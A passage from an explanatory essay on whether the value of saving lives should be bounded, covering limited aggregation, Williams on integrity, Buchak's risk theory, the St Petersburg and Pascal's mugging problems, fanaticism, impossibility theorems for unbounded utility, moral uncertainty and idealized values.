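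A follower of Taurek can accept this and say that the case changes once the rescuer knows who is where, because saving the five then gives the sixth no chance. Barnett thinks this reply preserves little of Taurek's view, and that the view fails even for rescues of strangers, the cases for which Taurek proposed it.

### Limits on which claims add up

Other philosophers think the number of deaths matters but deny that trivial harms can add up to outweigh a death. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each objection to a principle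 must come from an individual. No viewer has an objection nearly as serious as Jones's, and the viewers can't combine theirs.

Scanlon, as quoted in Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), lets the number of people affected matter when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) develops this into a rule. A person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim, and the decision-maker should satisfy the greatest total of the claims that count. Preventing enough cases of paraplegia can therefore take priority over saving a young adult's life, but preventing headaches cannot, however many there are.

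Voorhoeve decides which claims count by asking what a person may put before a stranger's life. A person may use his resources to save himself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger from a fatal illness, so a claim against paraplegia counts. But he may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so a claim against a headache does not count.

In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students in London and members of a philosophy mailing list, 64% gave the answers this rule requires. Another 31% would have saved the life in both cases, and 4% would have helped the other group in both if it were large enough. Voorhoeve warns that the survey probably attracted people interested in the question. But many respondents had training in this kind of argument and still kept the limit.

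The public may feel the same way. In 1990, Oregon officials ranked treatments for the state's Medicaid programme by cost-effectiveness and put capping teeth ahead of treating life-threatening appendicitis, which caused an outcry. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks the anger came from compassion for people who would be left to die. Voorhoeve thinks compassion is part of the basis for his rule, so the outcry is consistent with both Hausman's explanation and Voorhoeve's rule.

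This rule does not put a ceiling on value. Among claims that count, ten matter ten times as much as one, so the rule doesn't support paying the same to save 5,000 people as to save 50,000. It doesn't even require a ceiling on the total badness of headaches because, as Parfit pointed out, the urgency of a claim need not match the badness of an outcome. A person can think that enough minor pains would be worse than one person's agony and still think that she ought to relieve the agony.

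One objection is that the rule makes choices depend on options nobody will take. Suppose a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but a lost finger is too minor to count against a death. If a hospital can prevent either the paraplegia or the lost fingers, then under the rule it should save the fingers. If it discovers that it could instead save one dying patient, the fingers no longer count, so it should prevent the paraplegia, even though the patient will still die.

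Voorhoeve replies that promises work in the same way. A man may refuse to give his spare room to an asylum seeker because he prefers to live alone. If a friend to whom he once promised the room now asks for it, he may no longer keep it empty, but he may give it to the asylum seeker instead of the friend. The example shows that a request can reasonably rule out one option without having to be granted, although it is easier to see why a promise should rule out living alone than why a death should rule out saving fingers.

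Tomlin raises a harder problem about how claims are grouped. Suppose claims to be saved from death, severe impairment and mild impairment have strengths of 95, 10 and 1.1, and that mild impairment counts against severe impairment but not against death. Ten people facing severe impairment then outweigh one dying person by 100 to 95. Now add ten people facing mild impairment to each group. If rescuers compare each claim with the strongest one in the other group, only the added claims in the dying person's group count. That group now wins by 106 to 100, although the same claims were added to both.

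If rescuers instead compare every claim with the strongest one in either group, adding a dying person to a group can mean that they should no longer save it. Two hundred people facing mild impairment, with a total of 220, outweigh 11 facing severe impairment, with a total of 110. If a dying person joins the 200, their claims stop counting and the group's total falls to 95, which is less than 110. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) offers a newer version of the view that is meant to handle more complex cases. Until some version does so convincingly, the intuition about headaches is better supported than the rules philosophers have built on it.

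### Williams on integrity

A person may also limit what she does for others because she has a life of her own. One LessWrong reader remembered a religious tract from childhood about a man who gives away so much that he can't justify buying food to stay alive. If every stranger's life counts fully and there is always another stranger to help, it is hard to say when he should have stopped giving.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams argued that requiring people to follow the total of consequences can attack their integrity. In his example, George, a chemist with a family to support, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and speed up the research, so adding up the consequences favours taking it. But George has built his life around commitments that include his opposition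 to these weapons. Williams thought that asking him to set this opposition aside whenever the consequences favour doing so treats him as a channel for producing good results.

Critics reply that George cares more about keeping his hands clean than about the weapons' victims. Williams answered in a later essay that someone who acts on a commitment is usually thinking about what he is committed to, not about himself. This defends George well, since he is thinking about weapons, but it is a poor defence of a donor who stops giving once she feels satisfied. Her limit depends on her feelings and would be the same if twice as many people needed help.

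Williams's argument supports giving extra weight to a person's own projects, not capping the value of other people's lives. Samuel Scheffler made this weight explicit in 1982, proposing that people may count their own interests more heavily than a neutral observer would. If a musician may count her losses 1,000 times over, she can keep an evening of quartet practice worth one unit to her unless she could use the time to give others more than 1,000 units. The benefits to others still add up, so a large enough total outweighs her loss. Williams accepted something similar in another example, in which Jim can save 19 of 20 captives from a firing squad by shooting one himself. Williams thought that Jim probably should.

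One can therefore accept Williams's point and still value lives linearly. In *Overriding Virtue*, Chappell (2019) argues that beneficence favours saving many distant people over a few nearby ones, but does not claim that beneficence is the whole of morality, so George could agree and still refuse the job.

### Hurka on the value of further people

Thomas Hurka defended a flattening curve in *Value and Population Size* (1983), proposing that an additional person adds less value the more people there already are. On his view, adding happy people to a small population improves the world almost as much as it would if value were total welfare, while average welfare matters most when the population is very large.

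The rule from the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, which multiplies average welfare by 1 − exp(−N/K), has this form. It also has a true ceiling, unlike a rule that multiplies average welfare by ln(N).

The difference matters for the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 100, and a life barely worth living has a welfare of 1. Under the logarithmic rule, 10^1,000 lives barely worth living would be as valuable as the first population, and any larger number would be better. Under the bounded rule with K = 10 billion, the first population is worth about 63, and no number of lives barely worth living can be worth more than 1.

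This argument for a ceiling doesn't depend on weak feelings or limited budgets, but the bounded rule has a troubling implication. Suppose 50 billion people have a welfare of 100, which the rule values at 99.3. Adding another 50 billion people with a welfare of 1 lowers the value to 50.5. Adding a billion people with a welfare of −10, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it only to 97.2. The rule therefore ranks creating a billion miserable people above creating 50 billion whose lives are worth living. Gustaf Arrhenius named this result the Sadistic Conclusion. Applying a bounded curve to total welfare would avoid it, but would rank populations exactly as total welfare does and so bring back the Repugnant Conclusion.

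Hurka's view also offers little support to the people who paid the same for small and large rescues, because it is about how many people should exist, not how many to rescue.

### Buchak on risk

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argues that a person's utilities and beliefs don't settle how much weight to give to the worse and better ways a gamble might turn out. On her view, even someone who values each additional life equally can reasonably be cautious about gambling with lives.

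Buchak's theory starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. If a gamble's outcomes run from x₁, the worst, to xₙ, the best, its risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, because she gives less weight to improvements she may not get.

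The rescue service can either save 900 people for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of saving 2,000 or nobody. Suppose its director values lives linearly, so u(n) = n, and weights a probability p of the better result by r(p) = p². She values the certain rescue at 900 and the gamble at 0 + 0.25 × 2,000 = 500, so she saves the 900. With this r, she values any gamble at the average of the worse result from two independent tries. For this gamble, both tries would save 2,000 people only a quarter of the time, so that average is 500.

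She makes the same choice as the bounded valuer with K = 1,000, but the value she places on lives has no ceiling, and she would take the gamble if the prize were more than 3,600 lives. Her preference for the certain rescue reflects her attitude to risk and isn't evidence of whether further lives matter less to her. Buchak's theory can also fit the usual Allais choices.

But like the people in Allais's test, the director can break the independence axiom, and then her preferences may reverse as she learns more. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a neighbouring service will arrive first and save all 2,000 people. If it doesn't, her own team must use either the safe plan or the gamble. Before she knows whether the other service will come, the safe plan gives her 900 lives for certain and an 80% chance of 1,100 more, which she values at 900 + 0.64 × 1,100 = 1,604. The gamble gives her a 90% chance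 of saving all 2,000, which she values at 0.81 × 2,000 = 1,620, so she chooses the gamble. If she then hears that the other service isn't coming, she values the safe plan at 900 and the gamble at 500, so she prefers the safe plan. She could therefore pay for two switches that cancel out, as the director did in the earlier example.

Her choices also depend on whether she considers emergencies one at a time. Over 100 such independent emergencies, the safe plan always saves 90,000 people, while the gamble saves 100,000 on average. She values the series of gambles at about 94,400, so she would choose to gamble every time. But if she judges each emergency by itself, she refuses every gamble and saves 90,000. She can avoid this by treating the emergencies as a single choice, but then she would have little reason to be cautious about any one of them.

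The people in danger could complain too. If the director chooses by lot whom to save, the gamble gives each of them a better chance of survival than the safe plan does, as in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem. Buchak has suggested elsewhere that people who choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. This rule wouldn't justify the safe plan here, because even the most cautious person who cares only about her own survival prefers the higher chance of living.

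## Does reflection on extreme cases lead back to bounds?

A person can distrust her feelings about large numbers and still conclude that her values have a ceiling. She might accept every argument for multiplying instead of trusting those feelings, and then ask what unbounded values would require of her when the chance of winning a prize is tiny but the prize can be arbitrarily large. Philosophers and economists have studied such cases for three hundred years, and many of the problems they found don't depend on whether anyone can imagine a billion people.

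In the St Petersburg gamble, which dates from 1713, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. Suppose the gamble saves 2 lives if the first toss lands heads, 4 if heads first comes up on the second toss, 8 if on the third, and so on. The chances of these results are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each result adds one expected life, and because there are infinitely many results, the expected number of lives saved is infinite. Someone who values lives linearly should therefore give up the certain rescue of any finite number of people for one play of this gamble, even though it has a 75% chance of saving at most four people.

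Daniel Bernoulli's remedy was a logarithmic curve, which flattens as the numbers grow. On this curve, the gamble is only as good as saving about 4.3 people for certain. But the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prizes are about 6, 54, 2,980 and 8.9 million lives, and so on, their logarithmic value doubles each time and the total is again infinite. Only a ceiling on value rules out every version of the problem. On the curve 1 − exp(−n/K), the original gamble is as good as saving about 10 people for certain if K is 1,000, and about 33 if K is 10 billion.

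In Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007, a stranger demands $5 and says he will otherwise use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people. Suppose $5,000 would save one life elsewhere, so that $5 is worth a thousandth of a life. Someone who values lives linearly should then pay if the chance that he is telling the truth, multiplied by the number of people he names, is more than a thousandth. If she thinks the chance is too small for that, he can name a bigger number.

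One reply is that the mugger's story becomes less likely at least as fast as the number grows, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if so many lives depended on one person's five dollars. Some people call this a leverage penalty. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered, in the discussion of his essay *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), that if the universe could hold that many people whose fate depends on one decision, it could also hold that many people making ordinary decisions like hers. The penalty may give her a reason to refuse the mugger, but it leaves a small chance that everything she does has enormous stakes.

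A ceiling limits how much the mugger's threat can matter to her. If she values lives saved on the bounded curve with K = 10 billion, a thousandth of a life is worth one ten-trillionth of the ceiling. She refuses whenever she thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is lower than that, whatever number he names. But this protects her only against threats to goods whose value has a ceiling. If he threatens torture, and she thinks suffering can get worse without limit, he can again name a number large enough to make her pay.

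### A chain of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas build their paradox from steps that each look sensible. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%. Each further trade also multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 693 trades, she has about a 50% chance of surviving the night. After 10,000 trades, the prize is 10^10,000 years, but her chance of getting it is about 1 in 22,000, and otherwise she dies that night.

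She can respond in three ways. She can accept the whole chain and prefer a tiny chance of a large enough good to any certain modest good. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and most other philosophers now call it fanaticism. She can refuse some trade however large the prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or she can give up transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

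Under expected utility theory, whether someone is reckless or timid depends entirely on whether her utility has a ceiling. The bounded valuer with K = 1,000 years stops after four trades, with a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years. With K = 10 billion, she stops after eleven, with a 98.9% chance of 100 billion years. The logarithmic valuer, whose utility has no ceiling, stops after about a thousand trades, but only because the prizes grow too slowly. If each trade multiplied the number of digits in the prize by ten, she would never stop.

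The kind of caution Buchak defends wouldn't stop someone from taking the trades either. A person with linear value who weights a probability p by p² would take every trade, because each one multiplies the weighted value by 0.999² × 10, which is still almost 10.

Another way to be timid is to ignore very small chances, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 would still accept all 10,000 trades and would not refuse one until she had made 11,507. She also has to treat chances just above and just below her threshold very differently. Beckstead and Thomas point out that even on the most careful version of this view, creating one life with a probability slightly above the threshold is at least as good as creating 10^80 lives with a probability slightly below it.

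### What each answer costs

Giving up transitivity exposes a person to the kind of exploitation described earlier, since the devil can charge her to go back to the first ticket and then begin again. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this response, but they think it is fair to become more confident in it because their paradox raises new problems for the other two responses and none for this one.

Someone who refuses a trade must turn down any prize, however large, to avoid lowering her chances by a tenth of a percentage point. This may seem reasonable when she already has a 98.9% chance of 100 billion years, but it is harder to defend in another case from the same paper, where what she might lose is both small and unlikely.

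A raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. If the winning ticket comes up, a new design has a 99% chance of working and saving 10,000 people, and a 1% chance of failing and saving 999. Each later design saves ten times as many people as the one before when it works and one fewer when it fails. After 1,000 changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and saves nobody if it fails. The bounded valuer with K = 10 billion accepts the changes until the design saves a trillion people. She then refuses the change that would make it ten trillion, because one fewer person would survive in a case with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

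Accepting every trade also has implausible consequences. A linear valuer would rather have a second, untried St Petersburg gamble than any result of the first, however many people it saves. Yet the two gambles are the same, so she can't say that the second is better. This violates a principle that most people find obvious: if an option is better than everything another option could lead to, it is better than that option. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view violates either this principle or the even weaker one that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens. Their proof doesn't assume expected utility theory.

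A reckless person also becomes obsessed with infinite goods. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough finite life is better for her than a hundred certain years, the same chance of living forever must be better too. By the same reasoning, any chance of living forever, however small, is better for her than any certain finite life, however long. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly sure that nobody can achieve anything infinitely good. They can build a wonderful but finite society or spend their resources looking for an infinite payoff. If they are reckless, they will probably put almost everything into the search, even as they become more certain that it will fail.

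### The impossibility results

A gamble that is better than every one of its possible outcomes is strange. Christiano's essay shows that unbounded preferences can also lead someone into a contradiction, even if she has never written down a utility function. In a version with lives, suppose that instead of saving any given number of people for certain, she would always choose a coin toss that saves either three times as many or nobody. Suppose also that she would rather have an even chance of saving one person than save nobody.

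She could also be offered a gamble with a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, a 1/4 chance of saving 1 person, a 1/8 chance of saving 3, a 1/16 chance of saving 9, and so on. If she replaces every result with the coin toss she prefers to it, saving nobody becomes an even chance of saving 1, and saving 1 becomes an even chance of saving 3. She has improved every result, so the new gamble should be better. But its chance of saving nobody is half of 1/2 plus half of 1/4 plus half of 1/8 and so on, which is 1/2. Its chance of saving 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and its chance of saving 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8. The new gamble is identical to the old one, so her preferences imply that the gamble is better than itself.

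The proof uses three premises:

- **Unbounded preferences.** There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before.
- **Dominance.** Replacing every part of a gamble with something better makes the gamble better, even when it has infinitely many parts.
- **Antisymmetry.** Two gambles can't each be better than the other, so no gamble is better than itself.

It assumes that she has preferences about gambles with infinitely many possible results, but not that her preferences are transitive or that she can compare every pair of options.

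If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, a weaker form of dominance is enough. Suppose a gamble's possible results have values of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.69 and so on. If we add these products in pairs from the beginning, every pair has a negative sum, so the gamble seems worse than nothing. If we instead set aside the first product, which is positive, and add the rest in pairs, every pair has a positive sum, so the gamble seems better than nothing.

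Savage's 1954 axioms lead to a similar result. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Around 1970, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed that the full set of axioms implies that utility is bounded, which Savage had not noticed when he proposed them.

The argument for bounds relies mostly on Savage's seventh axiom. Roughly, if a person prefers one option to every possible result of another, she must like the first at least as much as the second. Suppose someone with linear value can have the St Petersburg gamble or an improved version in which the smallest prize is 3 lives instead of 2. The improved version is clearly better. But each of its possible results is a finite number of lives, and she prefers the original gamble to any finite number. By the seventh axiom, she must then like the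 original at least as much as the improved version, which is a contradiction.

The proof also assumes that probabilities can be arbitrarily small and that preferences cover every way of assigning outcomes to events. Without the seventh axiom, utility can be unbounded, but the theory then guarantees that expected utility gives the right ranking only for gambles with finitely many possible results. The linear valuer breaks no rule if she faces only such gambles, which is why the consistency arguments for multiplying did not rule out her view.

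She could say that real choices never involve infinitely many outcomes, or that very good and very bad outcomes are always unlikely enough to keep the sums finite. Several readers of Christiano's essay preferred one of these answers. Christiano doubts that they describe anyone's actual uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to universes of every size already faces something like a St Petersburg gamble in the number of happy people there will be. He thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utility, and that anyone committed to unbounded utility should consider giving up probability as a description of uncertainty.

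Discussing an earlier argument of this kind by the philosopher Vann McGee, Yudkowsky said that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that he loves life without any upper limit. This is a fair reply to someone who wants him to change his values only to make a theorem work. But values that lead to a contradiction can't guide a choice in the cases where it arises. If he keeps them, he has to give up one of the other premises, and a person looking for reflective equilibrium may find it harder to give up the dominance principle than to accept an upper limit on how much they value longer life.

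### The price of a ceiling

Accepting a ceiling also means accepting some odd choices. On the curve 1 − exp(−N/K), where N is the number of people alive, a population of 3K already has a value of 0.9502. A gamble with a 5% chance of killing everyone has a value of at most 0.95, so the bounded valuer refuses it however large the prize. More generally, she refuses any risk of losing everyone greater than exp(−N/K), which is 45% when N is 0.8K and 0.0045% when N is 10K.

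Many people would agree with her about the 5% risk, since they don't think that a larger population could make up for the deaths of everyone alive. Fewer would accept what a ceiling implies in Beckstead and Thomas's example, which involves a fair coin. One option gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra years of happy life.

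Wilkinson (2020, *In Defense of Fanaticism*) argues that people who reject fanaticism face worse problems than people who accept it. They must turn down attractive trades like the ones the devil offers, and they must either rank similar pairs of gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices can also depend on events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt.

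The last of these problems is serious for someone who applies a bounded curve to everyone who exists. As the distant planet example showed, a known number of people elsewhere doesn't change how she ranks two rescue plans on the exponential curve, but uncertainty about that number can. Suppose K is 10 billion, an asteroid is about to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 99% chance that other galaxies contain 300 billion people and a 1% chance that they are empty. One plan will save all 8 billion people on Earth, but only if the other galaxies are inhabited. The other will save one person, but only if they are empty. She prefers the second plan by a wide margin, because if the galaxies are inhabited, total value is already so close to the ceiling that saving everyone on Earth adds almost nothing.

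Wilkinson's remaining objection concerns what someone who refuses long shots would think if she knew more. Suppose she is very unsure how much good there was in ancient India, and she wants to avoid the problem about Egypt by saying that the past makes no difference to her choice. She would then refuse a long shot whatever she learned about India. But if her uncertainty is spread widely enough, taking the long shot gives the world at least as good a chance of reaching any given total of value as refusing it does, and a better chance of reaching some totals. So she has a strong reason to take it before she learns anything, even though she knows she would refuse it afterwards.

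The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell examined the arguments about distant events and about future knowledge in 2023 and found neither persuasive, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism too. The linear valuer with two St Petersburg gambles, for example, knows that she will prefer the untried one whatever she learns about the other, but she doesn't prefer it now. Russell allows that narrower versions of the principles, which leave out such gambles, might still support fanaticism, and its defenders have since argued that these versions are justified. The asteroid example doesn't rely on any general principle, though, so anyone who finds that choice unacceptable still has a reason to reject a ceiling on the world's total.

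### Which ceiling?

Neither St Petersburg nor the chain of trades requires a ceiling anywhere near as low as people's choices suggest. The curve fitted to the payments for birds had a K of 834, and the cautious choice in the rescue gamble fits a K of 1,000.

| Lives saved | K = 1,000 | K = 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of saving 1 million people, compared with saving 1,000 | 1.58 times as much | 999.95 times as much |
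| Smallest certain rescue that is better than an even chance of saving any number | 694 | about 6.9 billion |
| Certain rescue as good as the St Petersburg gamble | about 10 | about 33 |
| Where she stops in the devil's chain, starting from one life | 10,000 | 100 billion |

Both people avoid fanaticism, but the one with K = 10 billion still multiplies in ordinary decisions. The case for a ceiling therefore doesn't justify the flat payments in the bird survey.

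The theorems do even less to settle where the ceiling should be, because any finite ceiling satisfies them. Someone with K = 10^10,000 has bounded values and violates none of Savage's axioms, but she still accepts the first 10,000 trades and pays a mugger who names a large enough number below her ceiling. To refuse the trades and the mugger, she needs a much lower ceiling, and her only reason to choose one is that the long shots seem wrong. A person can reject unbounded value because of the theorems alone, without relying on her intuitions about huge numbers, but she does rely on them if she then picks K = 10 billion.

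A ceiling may also make less difference to judgments about the far future than people expect. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine which moral views imply that a future could easily be nearly as good as possible. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives around one star. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future spread across billions of galaxies, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of this utopia. They say that such choices can seem fanatical and that this is one motive for a ceiling, but they think a near-best future is also hard to achieve on most bounded views.

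If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, they argue, then humanity's contribution is probably such a small part of the total that the curve is almost straight over that range. This is true of a curve that levels off slowly, such as N/(N+K), but need not be true of the exponential curve, which keeps the same shape however many people live elsewhere. On that curve, if humanity's own future could be many times larger than K, its value still levels off.

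If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the answer depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose one good solar system gets halfway to the ceiling, and bad things are totaled separately on a matching curve. Then in a civilization spanning around 10^22 stars, a single solar system's worth of misery cancels at least half of the best achievable value, so only a future almost free of bad things comes close to the best.

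A nearly ideal future is easier to reach if goods and bads are added together before the curve is applied. But then a million galaxies of misery, enough happy galaxies to balance them exactly, and one common-sense utopia would together count as a mostly great future. Without the utopia, the same universe would be no better than extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse also object that views that judge outcomes by the difference humanity makes can favour an option that gives the world a worse chance of reaching each level of goodness. And if bad things have no limit while good things do, a small risk of a terrible future can make extinction look better than survival.

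### Uncertainty between the two views

Many people who think through these cases will stay unsure whether they would endorse a ceiling. One natural approach is to treat this like any other uncertainty, giving each view a weight that reflects how likely it is to be right and averaging. Suppose someone is 99.9% confident in the bounded curve with K = 10 billion and gives the remaining 0.1% to linear value, and that the two views agree on the value of the first life. Her combined utility for n lives is

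0.999 × (1 − exp(−n/K)) + 0.001 × n/K

Because the linear part keeps growing without limit after the bounded part stops at 0.999, she accepts every trade in the devil's chain, just as she would if she were certain that value is linear.

Beckstead and Thomas show that this result is general. They apply Harsanyi's theorem with moral theories in place of people and the uncertain person as the observer, so her utility must be a positively weighted sum of the theories' utilities. One unbounded theory makes the whole sum unbounded, and a lower credence in that theory only means that the prize has to be larger. She could avoid this by following whichever theory she thinks most likely, but then she would ignore a view she thinks is 49% likely to be right, even when the view she follows is indifferent.

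An average also needs a common scale, and the result can depend on which scale is used. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a person who divides her credence equally between one unbounded view and two bounded ones. If extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1 on all three, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view. The average is 0.533, so the unbounded view doesn't dominate. But this scale depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers found that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. A person using this method would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices whose effects hadn't changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this absurd, and think that on more plausible scales the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is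 larger for the unbounded view than for the bounded ones.

Bargaining limits the unbounded view in another way. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that a person imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The number of delegates doesn't increase with the stakes, so delegates with 1% of the seats can't outvote the rest by claiming that more is at risk. They can gain influence only by offering the other delegates something they want.

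Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) returns to a deal of this kind from his earlier essay. Tom wants as many good lives as possible, and Eve cares mainly about herself. They think it equally likely that the universe can support an unimaginably large amount of computation or only about 10^120 operations. Tom promises Eve his whole fortune of $1 million if the universe is small, and she promises him $100,000 if it is large. Both are better off by their own standards, because almost everything Tom hopes for depends on the large universe. A delegate with a low ceiling could take Eve's side of the deal, since the extra computation would be worth little to that delegate.

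The best current estimates favour the smaller figure. If a person's delegates had made this bargain before anyone had these estimates, the delegates who value lives without limit would now have little say over what she does. The result of a bargain depends on what each side has to offer, so she wouldn't be maximizing one fixed utility function, and the argument from Harsanyi's theorem wouldn't apply to her.

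But nobody made the deal, and Dai accepts that someone who values lives without limit may see no reason to honour it. She might instead look for ways to affect a larger universe, such as one that might be simulating ours. Dai says he isn't sure whether this would be another form of Pascal's mugging.

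## Do different ways of idealizing a person's values give the same answer?

Someone unsure whether her values have a ceiling could ask what she would value if she knew more, thought harder or resolved the conflicts among her beliefs. Philosophers have proposed several such procedures. All of them would correct a donor who misread how many children an appeal would help, but they can give different answers for a donor who read the number correctly and still thinks that helping eight children matters little more than helping one.

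### Reflective equilibrium

The search for reflective equilibrium has a narrow and a wide version. In the narrow version, a person adjusts only her judgments about cases and the principles that would explain them. In the wide version, she also considers rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and her other relevant beliefs. According to Kauppinen and Hirvelä, in 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels turned the wide version into a method for choosing between moral theories.

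One example is whether a benefit to one person can compensate for a harm to another. Rawls thought it can't, because he assumed that people are fundamentally separate. Parfit thought the boundaries between people were less important, which makes such trade-offs easier to accept. So in a wide reflective equilibrium, a person's view of what a self is can change how much weight she gives to the number of people affected.

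Kauppinen and Hirvelä list eight choices that define a version of the method. With two options for each, that makes 256 versions. One choice is whether to count as distorting the influences the person thinks distort her judgment or the ones that actually do. Another is whether she adjusts her beliefs one at a time, guided by her confidence in each, or compares whole systems of belief.

Suppose Nora and Leo read one appeal for a sick child and another for eight, and feel equally moved by both. They start with the same two beliefs:

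- Every child counts equally, so helping eight is worth eight times as much as helping one.
- Helping eight children matters only slightly more than helping one.

Nora is more confident of the first belief, and Leo of the second. When two beliefs clash, both of them give up the one they are less confident of. Nora drops the second belief and concludes that her feelings don't keep up with what she values. Leo drops the first. He still thinks that no child matters more than another, but he no longer infers that the value of helping them adds up. His new view might follow the bounded curve with K = 0.5, on which helping eight children is worth about 1.16 times as much as helping one. Both now have consistent beliefs and no wish to change them.

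Other rules for handling a clash would have led them elsewhere:

| Rule | Where Nora ends | Where Leo ends |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the belief held with less confidence | Linear value | Bounded value |
| First set aside judgments that come from strong feelings | Linear value | Linear value |
| Keep judgments about cases and revise the principles | Bounded value | Bounded value |

Nora and Leo agree under the second rule and under the third, but the two rules give opposite answers. Rawls set aside judgments made in the heat of emotion, but this doesn't clearly favour the second rule, because Leo can calmly make the same judgment the next day. Nora will think his feelings have distorted it, while Leo will think they have informed it.

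Wide reflection gives Leo more reason to reconsider. On his curve, saving one of the eight children for certain is better than an 85% chance of saving them all. If he draws lots to choose the one, each child has a 12.5% chance of survival, compared with 85% if he gambles. As in Harsanyi's argument, everyone in danger would want him to gamble. He could raise his ceiling so far that it doesn't affect choices involving only eight children. Or he could take the gamble but still give the same sum to both appeals, explaining that his gift is his share of the work and doesn't measure what the children are worth. Neither response commits him to Nora's view that value is linear at every scale. Wide reflection makes a very low ceiling hard to keep, but he could still keep a high one.

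Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that people who start from identical beliefs can also reach different conclusions, because many versions of the method don't specify how to adjust those beliefs. They doubt that coherence alone justifies a belief, and suggest that the method is better seen as a way to reach moral understanding and to be able to justify one's convictions to others. Rawls wrote in 1974 that one could set aside the question of moral truth and study the moral views people would hold under suitable conditions. For that purpose, the method hasn't failed if Nora and Leo reach different views, since they may simply value different things.

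### Full information

Other philosophers idealize a person by improving her knowledge rather than how well her beliefs fit together. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of him would want him to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

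Unlike Lonnie, Leo already knows the key fact, that there are eight children, so more information could change his response mainly by making the children more vivid. The effect may depend on how the information is presented, as in the experiment that described several children as a single unit. Leo may respond strongly to each child if he reads eight life stories in turn, but he may not if he sees one photograph of a crowded ward. A fully informed Leo would know both the stories and the photograph, and he would still need a reason to trust one response over the other.

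The order in which a person learns things could matter too. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would make him one too. After reading it, he would think the book had shown him the truth, but now he considers it brainwashing. If full information includes the novel, his idealized values may depend on whether he reads it before or after the books that would have strengthened his concern for others.

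David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could be fully informed about every life she might lead. If she tried the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. Someone who has tried many ways of living, for example, can no longer experience a sheltered religious community as a lifelong member does. Even if she forgot each life before starting the next, she would still have to compare them all at the end. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person who could appreciate every possible life would have to be so different from the original person that the original person might have no reason to accept her verdict.

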